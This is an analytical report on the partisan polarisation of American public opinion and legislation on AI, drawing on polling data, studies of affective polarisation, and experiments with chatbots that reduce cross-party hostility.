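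The gap between Democrats and Republicans over the speed of AI seems to have widened, from 9 points in YouGov's May poll to 12 in its July poll. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Some of the widening may come from changes in the questions. The answers to YouGov's May question add up to 100% and those to its July question to 89%, so the later version evidently left room for people who weren't sure.

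Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, but the parties are not moving in opposite directions. When Annenberg asked the same question in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government was doing too little. Both figures were higher by summer. The increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of Republicans turning against regulation. In Georgia in October, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found that 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

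### How the parties changed places

The clearest evidence that AI is becoming a party issue comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked the same question since 2021. The table gives the share of people who said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
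| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% | +14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% | +14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | +13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% | +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | −1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | −7 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, while the national figure did not change. The two parties' levels of concern were crossing around 2025, so anyone who looked only at that year's figures would have concluded that views on AI were unrelated to party.

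This looks like an early stage of party sorting. The gap between the parties in 2026 is only half as large as in 2021, but it now follows ideology. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely moved. The parties also switched places on jobs. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70% to 68%.

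Most of the fall in Republican concern about AI, from 59% to 49% since 2023, must have come from Republicans who stayed and became less concerned, or from less concerned people who joined the party. Sorting can also happen when people switch parties without changing their minds, but for departures alone to produce this fall, about 20 of every 100 Republicans would have had to leave, all of them concerned about AI.

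Republicans' falling concern is the closest match in the polls to the complacency that the claim predicts, but Democrats have become more worried. Pew's question is also about daily life, so a Republican who starts using a chatbot for recipes could become more relaxed about AI in general without changing her opinion on whether it might escape human control.

### What party leaders can do to opinion

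Few voters have time to study AI policy, and a party leader's position gives them a shortcut, which political scientists call a cue. After the midterms, voters were hearing opposite cues. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes President Trump saying he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. In the same week, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said her party's first priority should be a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

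Those statements came too late to explain Pew's June figures. But the gap between the parties changed most between 2024 and 2025, when Trump returned to the White House and began to favour rapid development. That timing is consistent with voters taking cues from party leaders, and also with Democrats losing confidence in whoever was supervising the technology.

According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), a 2013 experiment by Druckman and colleagues on oil drilling and an immigration bill found that people moved towards their own party's position only when the researchers presented the parties as polarised. If opinion on AI works the same way, the appearance of a party fight could divide voters more than the parties' actual positions do.

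However, *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views. Earlier experiments had found strong effects, but mostly with artificial material. Real articles also give readers facts and arguments, which probably weaken the influence of a politician's name. So a few headlines about Trump and superintelligence are unlikely to have moved Republicans by 10 points, but years of consistent signals might move them that far.

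Republicans have received mixed signals. Trump praises AI but has issued an order against "woke AI", and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants to make AI developers liable for harm. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Republicans as openly split over a proposed ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that these voters prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies, and that voters agreed more with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen. The institute has taken a side in this dispute and chose which statements to test, but the result is consistent with the Annenberg figures.

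Voters have not settled on which party they trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. About four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. So AI is less partisan than other issues, but most Democrats already assume their candidate would have handled it better. Many of them probably know little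 about Harris's views on AI and answered based on their opinion of Trump.

The change may have started earlier in legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how American policymaking on AI, which at first appeared bipartisan, became subject to "partisan triggers".

A few survey experiments have looked at AI itself. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded whether they signed online petitions. They conclude that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise. If so, party conflict over AI could hurt the testing bill even if it made one camp more worried, because fewer people would act on their worry. But they ran the survey in late 2024, when AI was much less prominent.

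There is little evidence on how reassurance affects public opinion about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. Messages about energy use are very different from messages about extinction, but the result shows that good news about one aspect of AI can reduce support for regulation.

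### Why the two messages work against each other

In the letters to Carol and Dana, the message that the other party is wicked can undermine the message that AI is harmless. People who despise a party tend to reject what it believes, so if Carol learns that Democrats fear AI, her dislike of them gives her a reason to be calm. But Dana then has a reason to fear AI, because she sees Republicans, whom she dislikes, dismissing the danger.

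Suppose 55 of every 100 people in each party worry about AI, and a reassurance campaign alone would persuade 5 of them to stop, leaving 50. Now suppose the parties are also hostile to each other. Another 10 Republicans stop worrying because they don't want to sound like Democrats, and 10 Democrats start worrying because Republicans seem so relaxed. That leaves 40 worried Republicans and 60 worried Democrats. The average is still 50, so hostility hasn't reduced worry any further overall, and more Democrats are worried than before the campaign began.

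The numbers are invented, but Pew's polling since 2023 shows the same pattern, with a flat average and two camps moving apart. This shows that the outcome in the claim, where both camps are calm, has not been happening as AI becomes a party issue, though it doesn't show that hostility caused the movement.

A sender who only wanted to stop a bipartisan bill might be satisfied with calming one party, since a bill that needs votes from both can fail if one loses interest. But doing so would also give the other party a popular cause. The resulting dispute could also reinforce itself. Gidron, Horne and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, ran an experiment in ten countries and found that ordinary policy disputes can themselves cause hostility between camps. A fight over AI could therefore make Carol and Dana dislike each other more, giving each another reason to reject the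 other's view of AI.

The two messages could still work together if each camp thought the other was the one alarmed about AI. Each letter blames the bill on the other side, so each woman could dismiss the danger as the other side's invention. Such a campaign depends on voters not knowing where the parties stand, and the conflicting polls on which party people trust suggest that many still don't know. The campaign becomes harder to sustain each time a president praises superintelligence or a prominent Democrat calls for a pause, because Dana can then see which side is alarmed.

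Political hostility could also distract people from AI altogether. If Carol and Dana spend the year furious about immigration, they might ignore AI without forming a partisan opinion on it or believing that it is safe. Distracting people takes much less persuasion than changing their views on AI, and this explanation fits the polls better than the idea that both sides are calm about AI.

### Worried voters with other priorities

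Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So only around 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but they seem to have been hardly more likely to name it than other voters.

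Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, although AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks the report with this ranking as a Democratic messaging document, because the report ends by identifying which statements about AI win votes for Democrats. That is a good reason to distrust the report's choice of messages, but a firm trying to promote AI as an issue would have little motive to rank it 29th.

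Two polls on the midterms suggest that many voters considered AI important but few voted mainly because of it. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In NBC's exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, as MeriTalk reports. The results probably differ because Cygnal had people choose what mattered most, whereas the exit poll let them call any number of things important and included data centres in the question.

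Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as an industry Democrats should crack down on. Many voters would apparently welcome a law if somebody else did the work of passing it. In Park and Tegmark's terms, they see a benefit in joining, but not enough to justify the effort.

An issue that voters rank low can quickly become important to them. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how much the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If AI follows the same pattern, a campaign that relied on distraction would be vulnerable to a single serious accident. One of Jain's colleagues raises the problem that it may take a crisis to get people's attention, when some of the measures under discussion are meant to prevent that crisis.

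Overall poll figures also hide what people are worried about. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Answers also depend on the wording. Far more people will say they are concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival than will say that extinction is likely, and neither answer is good evidence of what they know. The Wisconsin survey found that about two-thirds knew AI can give a wrong answer even when asked for a fact. That is useful to know, but it wouldn't help anyone judge whether a safety test is good enough.

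People who use AI more are somewhat less afraid of it. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, 46% of weekly users were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it, according to Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026). Using AI might make people less afraid, but people who already fear it may also avoid using it. Either way, much of the public would still be afraid even if everyone used AI weekly.

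The best evidence that worry can lead to action comes from local votes on data centres. In November the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly. Voters were objecting partly to electricity bills and water use, so the results are weak evidence of fear about losing control of AI. They also only had to vote in a contest that others had organised, about a building near their homes.

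## Whether political hostility stops people from acting together

Carol and Dana could each vote against a data centre near home without trusting anyone in the other party. The AI testing bill needs a deal between the parties, and hostility could wreck that deal in several ways:

- Carol refuses to support the bill because Democrats support it, whatever it contains.
- Dana likes the bill but expects Republicans to go back on it once they have what they want.
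- Carol's senator expects her to vote against anyone who compromises with Democrats, so he doesn't compromise. He may be wrong about her.
- The two women stop accepting the same facts. An accident that alarms Dana looks to Carol like something the liberal media invented.

People who worry about polarisation often assume such effects. Eichengreen (2020), in *Individualism, Polarization and Recovery from the COVID-19 Crisis*, writes that when one party's spokesmen endorse masks, members of the other party reject them "instinctively and automatically", but he doesn't test this claim.

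### Covid-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was a threat that people could reduce only by acting together, and it reached the United States when supporters of the two parties already disliked each other intensely. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2020) used location data from 15 million smartphones a day and found that, between March and May 2020, counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. A county's vote was more strongly associated with distancing than its income, population density or number of local cases were. Infections later grew faster in the pro-Trump counties, though the researchers cautioned that they had not shown that partisanship was the cause, Newswise reports.

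Party is also an imperfect measure of hostility. A Republican might have kept going out because he despised Democrats, trusted Trump, or had a job he couldn't do from home. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) found that Republican partisanship went with more movement when governments tightened restrictions, but less when deaths rose. That would make sense if Republicans resented the rules but still feared the disease. If AI is similar, a visible accident might sway Carol even though a law proposed by Democrats would not.

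*How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of hostility from that of party. The researchers surveyed 3,345 Americans about their feelings towards the other party in July 2019, before anyone had an opinion on Covid-19. In April 2020 they asked 2,484 of the same people to rate either the United States' response to the pandemic or President Trump's, assigning the question at random. The table gives party supporters' predicted ratings, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

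| | Rating of the United States' response | Rating of Trump's response |
|---|---|---|
| Least hostile Democrats | 2.42 | 1.96 |
| Most hostile Democrats | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Least hostile Republicans | 1.31 | 1.94 |
| Most hostile Republicans | 3.11 | 3.14 |

Unlike the least hostile people, the most hostile hardly distinguished between the country and its president. They treated a question about how the United States was coping as a question about Trump, and their answers differed by almost two points between the parties. Support for an AI testing bill could split in the same way if Carol and Dana saw it only as one party's bill.

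Druckman and colleagues measured hostility before Covid-19, so the pandemic can't have caused it. But hostile people may also follow partisan news more closely or hold stronger political views, and either could explain some of the gap. Criticising a government's response is also different from refusing to help.

There is less evidence about what people actually did. For *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues (2025) screened 2,021 articles and found nine studies that met their criteria, all from the United States or Europe. The table shows some of the results for affective polarisation.

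| People or places studied | Outcome | Association with hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,753 people in 24 American states | Number of nine precautions taken | 0.23 more among hostile people whose governor was from the other party |
| 2,064 Americans | Support for Covid-19 policies | Lower among more hostile Republicans |
| The same 2,064 | Changes in behaviour | None detected |
| 23,908 Americans | Vaccination | None detected |
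| 165 regions in 20 European countries | Change in deaths in 2020 | None detected |

Hostility was linked to lower support for policies among Republicans, but not to any clear change in behaviour. In one case it was linked to slightly more caution, perhaps because people who distrusted their governor decided to protect themselves. Support for a policy is closer than behaviour to what the AI bill needs, so the finding on Republicans is the most worrying one in the table.

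Disagreement over policy was more consistently linked with vaccination than dislike of political opponents was. In a study of 1,427 Americans, Republicans' odds of intending to get vaccinated were 0.59 times Democrats' among people who scored low on a polarisation scale, and 0.10 times among those who scored high. If 80% of the Democrats in each group intended to get vaccinated, these ratios would imply about 70% of the less polarised Republicans and 29% of the more polarised ones did too. But all nine studies that Ipekci and colleagues reviewed measured people at a single point in time, so we can't tell from them whether polarisation changed people's response to the pandemic or the response changed polarisation. The reviewers also rated most of the samples as having a high or unclear risk of bias.

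In *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found that political ideology predicted beliefs about treatments even among American critical care physicians, as it did among the general public. The split was related to a preference for partisan cable news but not to how much scientific research people had seen. The study shows that political camps can come to disagree about facts, but it doesn't show that hostility is the reason, because it measured ideology and not dislike of the other side.

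### Climate policy

In 1990, under a Republican president, Congress created a market in permits for the pollution that causes acid rain, and large majorities of both parties supported it. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, promised a similar market for greenhouse gases. A year later, when the policy had become associated with President Obama, the House passed a bill to set one up by 219 votes to 212. Only eight Republicans voted for the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

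*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) varied which party appeared to have proposed a climate policy, and found that Democrats and Republicans both preferred policies they thought came from their own side. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) compared news coverage with opinion polls, and argued that statements by Democratic politicians had helped make Republicans more sceptical about climate change. That is the first mechanism on the list, in which people refuse something because their opponents want it.

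However, people can use a party label to infer what a policy contains, as well as whom to dislike. If Dana hears that Republicans wrote a climate bill, she may reasonably guess that it is weak. The earlier finding that cues in real news coverage barely move opinion is another reason for caution.

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, proposed a carbon tax to address climate change and then lost his 2010 primary with less than 30% of the runoff vote. He had also voted for the unpopular bank rescue of 2008, so the tax proposal may not have decided the result. But his defeat could still discourage colleagues from making similar proposals, even if they didn't know exactly why he lost.

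### Games with money

Economic games test cooperation more directly, because players lose money if they misjudge each other. In a public goods game, four players might each have $10 and choose how much to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everybody puts in everything, each ends with $20. But if Carol keeps her $10 while the other three put in all of theirs, she ends with $25 and they get $15 each. A player who expects the others to do what Carol did has good reason to keep her money too.

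*Tribalism in America* reports on games of this kind played by a representative sample of 1,210 Americans in May 2019. The researchers compared how participants treated supporters of their own party and of the other party, and concluded that partisan bias in behaviour had grown since the Obama years.

Partisan bias seems to be weaker when people could gain from cooperating. Iyengar and Westwood used a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another. People gave supporters of their own party about 24% more than the average gift. In a trust game, where the gift grows before it reaches the recipient, who can return some of it, they gave only about 10% more. A bill that protects both parties' voters is more like the trust game, but legislators, unlike these players, also have to worry about what their own side will think of them.

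### Changing the hostility itself

To test whether hostility causes people to refuse cooperation, researchers have to change the level of hostility and measure the effects. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, did this in five experiments with 12,341 people. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a trust game with someone they believed supported the other party. This partner sent them a large share of the money in the friendly version and nothing in the unfriendly one. In both versions, participants understood that their own party was the main reason for the partner's decision.

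The friendly version improved feelings towards the other party enough to offset about three decades of growing hostility. It also made people more comfortable with the idea of dealing with the other party's supporters. But it didn't detectably change their support for democratic norms, their loyalty to their own party's legislators or their beliefs about unemployment and Covid-19 deaths.

One experiment is especially relevant to the AI bill. After the game, participants read about either the party-line votes or the cross-party votes of a real member of Congress from their own party. If hostility makes voters punish compromise, people who had just become less hostile should have viewed the member who compromised more favourably. Broockman and colleagues found no such effect.

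They argue that in real political choices, considerations such as the state of the economy or whether a legislator votes the way people want matter more than a general feeling about a party. An abstract survey question leaves these out, so dislike influences the answer more. This could be why *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) and other survey studies have linked hostility to weaker support for democratic norms.

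Other experiments had similar results, at least in the United States. *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) tested methods such as having people think of a friend in the other party or correcting their exaggerated ideas about its supporters. According to Scientific American, the experiments included 8,385 people. Hostility fell, but willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates and support for political violence did not. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, most of the treatments reduced hostility, but far fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices.

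Results differ outside the United States. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies in which people wrote down what their favourite party's supporters had in common with those of the party they liked least. In six of the countries, this warmed their feelings by 3 to 10 degrees. People also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. The university says they became more willing to compromise too, but in the published results, this change across the nine countries could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Swedes did become more willing to compromise, while Americans showed no clear change except, perhaps, in their feelings.

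Among these experiments, only the one on bipartisan votes and the questions about compromise came close to measuring whether people would act together, and neither mentioned AI. On that limited evidence, reducing American voters' hatred of the other party does little to increase their support for compromise.

These experiments do not settle whether increasing political hostility would do harm. Broockman and colleagues mostly reduced hostility rather than increasing it, and in the nine-country experiment, asking people to list differences between the camps did not increase dislike. The claim about AI concerns an increase in hostility, perhaps over many years, but these experiments measured only immediate effects.

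The experiments also changed only the participants' feelings. Dana learns nothing from a pleasant game with a stranger about whether Republican senators will keep their word, which is what matters in Weingast's model. A country where everyone knew the parties had calmed down might behave quite differently from a few thousand calmer individuals. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* reaches a similarly mixed conclusion, finding little evidence of a direct link between hostility and the decay of democracy, but judging that hostility has probably made the country harder to govern.

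### Odd allies on AI

American politicians have agreed fairly often about AI, mostly on what to oppose, which suggests that political hostility does not reliably prevent cooperation.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment with Democratic support. The House had already passed a version of the bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years.

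The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, before she abandoned the deal. Once the provision was certain to fail, Cruz voted to remove it too. The vote also left states free to act but created no safeguards, so senators who wanted strict rules for AI could vote with senators who only disliked federal interference.

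The dispute continued after the vote. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, both objected.

The parties have found it harder to write rules together, but they have tried. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) lists several bills with sponsors from both parties, including one to keep AI companions away from children, which had eight Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of AI developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk",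 according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another bipartisan bill would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. These bills closely resemble the one that Carol and Dana read about.

The most striking alliance was between the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist. On 15 September 2026, they spoke one after the other at a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reports that the other speakers included Blackburn, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, a teachers' union leader and a Catholic archbishop. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that Bannon told the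 audience they would struggle to find "two harder partisans" than Sanders and himself.

Sanders and Bannon agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, whereas Bannon wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress. Sanders also wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories. A conservative columnist wrote in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he shared nearly all of Sanders's fears but, as a believer in limited government, was reluctant to call for new regulation. People could disagree in these ways without any political hostility.

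### Why Congress had not acted

By autumn 2026, Congress had not passed general safeguards for advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from a package by Obernolte and Trahan cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

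Opposition from the president and Republican leaders is probably the best single explanation. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely decides what the House votes on, said that he supported guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety. A majority of House members can force a vote with a petition, but any Republicans who signed would be defying their own leaders. Their reluctance could have come more from loyalty to Trump, or fear of him, than from dislike of Democrats.

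Johnson also gave a reason unrelated to domestic hostility. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN, as WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports. Some politicians may use rivalry with China as an excuse, but the argument still has merit.

Lobbying is harder to assess. The industry's election spending may have frightened some legislators, but the largest companies don't oppose every rule. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. The fiercer argument was over the package's proposal to override state rules on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress extended it.

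Congress is also slow. The package began as a single 269-page draft that could have gone to as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it up. The FRONTIER Act was less than two months old when the House prepared to leave for the midterm campaign. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the election, some incoming Democratic committee leaders, competing with other Democrats, lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

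The Senate did cooperate on a related subject six days after the midterms. It voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The measure offered voters lower electricity bills, a benefit that is easier to explain than a lower risk of catastrophe.

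Hostility may still have contributed. Some Republicans might have pressed their leaders harder for a vote if working with Democrats carried no risk in a primary, and the attack on Senator Cornyn for dancing with a Democrat shows that the risk exists. But nobody has measured how many votes an AI bill lost because of that risk. Everything in the public record is also consistent with the parties getting along fairly well and the president opposing the bills.

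The new Congress offers a better test. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. If they all support a bill, they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans if every member votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* mentions both requirements and adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation.

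A bill's defeat by a few Republican votes doesn't by itself show whether those Republicans hated Democrats or feared Trump. A change of mind by Trump would provide better evidence. If Republicans then supported a bill they had blocked, presidential opposition was the main obstacle. If Democrats turned against their own ideas because Trump had adopted them, hostility would be a much better explanation.

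### Agreements between countries

A treaty on AI depends less directly on how individual citizens feel about each other. Governments that detest each other can make agreements when both fear the alternative. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's sites, so neither government had to trust the other's claims of compliance. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

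Sanders cited the Reagan and Gorbachev agreements when he called for a treaty to pause advanced AI. Such a treaty would answer Johnson's objection that only the United States would slow down, provided each country could check that the other was complying. Checking may be harder with AI than with missiles, which inspectors can count, because a company can copy a model or run it in a data centre that looks like any other.

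The United States and China have taken only a small step in this direction. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks do not limit AI development, but the two governments agreed to them in the same month that Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax and American politicians were fighting a bitter election campaign.

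Domestic hostility can still damage an agreement later. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so the new Democratic majority would need at least 11 Republican votes if every senator voted. A president can avoid this by making an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can then abandon it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and began to leave again when Trump returned. China would have reason to wonder whether the United States would keep a promise on AI after the next election.

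Opposing parties can also unite against a foreign rival. Lau, Frame and colleagues describe how a scandal over Nvidia and China in November 2026 led members of both American parties to push for tighter controls on chip exports. Carol and Dana might both approve of those controls, but China might refuse to sign any agreement because of them.

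## Countermeasures and how well they have worked

A campaign aimed at Carol and Dana could fail if they came to dislike each other's party less, resisted the chatbot's arguments, found out who was behind the messages, or trusted a common source on how dangerous AI is. Researchers have tested the first two possibilities in randomised experiments. The evidence on the other two comes mostly from what platforms and governments have tried.

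### Chatbots that reduce hostility

A Democrat may never discuss politics with a Republican, but could talk to a chatbot that plays one. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested this in five studies with 3,960 American partisans, using bots that answered as a typical member of the other party. The bots in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* either matched people's expectations or defied them, for example by playing a Republican who shared a Democrat's opposition to tariffs.

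Other researchers had people argue with chatbots. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked people to defend either their own view or the opposite one. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, used bots that argued against people's most extreme opinions, either bluntly or while asking questions and acknowledging the person's points. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, instructed a bot to move people's views towards the middle of a seven-point scale.

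| Experiment | Participants | Conversation | Hostility straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, final study | 1,104 Democrats | Five minutes | 9.8 degrees warmer towards Republicans | 1.0 degree after a week, which could be chance |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | 1,983 | Up to four exchanges | Gap between the parties 5.3 degrees smaller in the best version | No detectable effect after four weeks or more |
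| Zhu and colleagues | 527 | About 16 minutes | Down by about 0.3 standard deviations when people defended their own view | Rebounded within two weeks |
| Walter, first experiment | 811 | Six minutes | No detectable change in feelings | Opinions still more moderate after a month |
| Hruschka and Appel | 1,035 | At least six messages | 0.23 standard deviations warmer after the bot that listened | Not measured |

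The bots that played opponents seem to have worked partly by correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party. In one study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly shopping, when the average Republican mildly supported it (3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5). The bot's position of 3.1 understated Republican support, but was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses. People whose beliefs became more accurate also warmed more to the other party, though this correlation doesn't prove that accuracy caused the warmth.

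The immediate effects may be exaggerated. In the final study, someone who had just interviewed a bot playing a polite Republican could guess why a survey then asked how she felt about Republicans. The comparison group, who had argued with a bot about cats and dogs, were less able to guess. In a more convincing test, 1,069 people chose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real member of the other party or thinking about their own death, and they had to do whichever they chose. Among those who had talked to the political bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked to a bot about pets.

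In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a bot from the other party that agreed with the participant worked best, mostly by making participants feel warmer towards that party. A bot from the participant's own party that disagreed also narrowed the gap between feelings towards the two parties, by 3.1 degrees, but mainly because people cooled towards their own side, which doesn't make anyone less hostile.

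These figures are relative to people who talked to an agreeable bot from their own party. Even people who talked to a bot from the other party that disagreed with them ended up with a smaller gap than this group. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the agreeable bot widening the gap, and comparing the groups with one another can't separate that from a real improvement.

The result is still promising for AI policy, though nobody has tried this approach there. On many issues, a Republican bot would have to misrepresent Republicans to agree with Dana. But large majorities of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, so an accurate Republican bot would often agree with her about that. It could also show her that Republicans might support the testing bill, which is the kind of belief that matters in Weingast's model.

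Arguing against one's own opinion reduced hostility less than defending it did. Zhu and colleagues had expected it to be more useful, and classroom debates suggest that playing devil's advocate opens people's minds. The researchers suspect that people were less willing to reconsider their views after hearing an articulate AI defend those views. The AI conversations had no clear overall advantage over writing an essay alone, although only 58 people wrote essays, too few for a precise comparison. The rebound is also hard to interpret, because the second session asked about opponents on a new issue.

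Of the five experiments, only Walter's first had a lasting main effect, which was on opinions. The bot moved people's views on aid to Ukraine 0.39 points closer to the middle of the scale than a neutral bot did. In a second experiment, on immigration, a bot, human persuaders offered a $1 bonus for success, and a plain list of arguments all did about equally well. If this result holds more widely, a leaflet might be enough. But the middle isn't always the right target. On Ukraine it meant keeping support at its current level, and the equivalent for AI might be leaving the rules as they are, which would mean not passing the testing bill.

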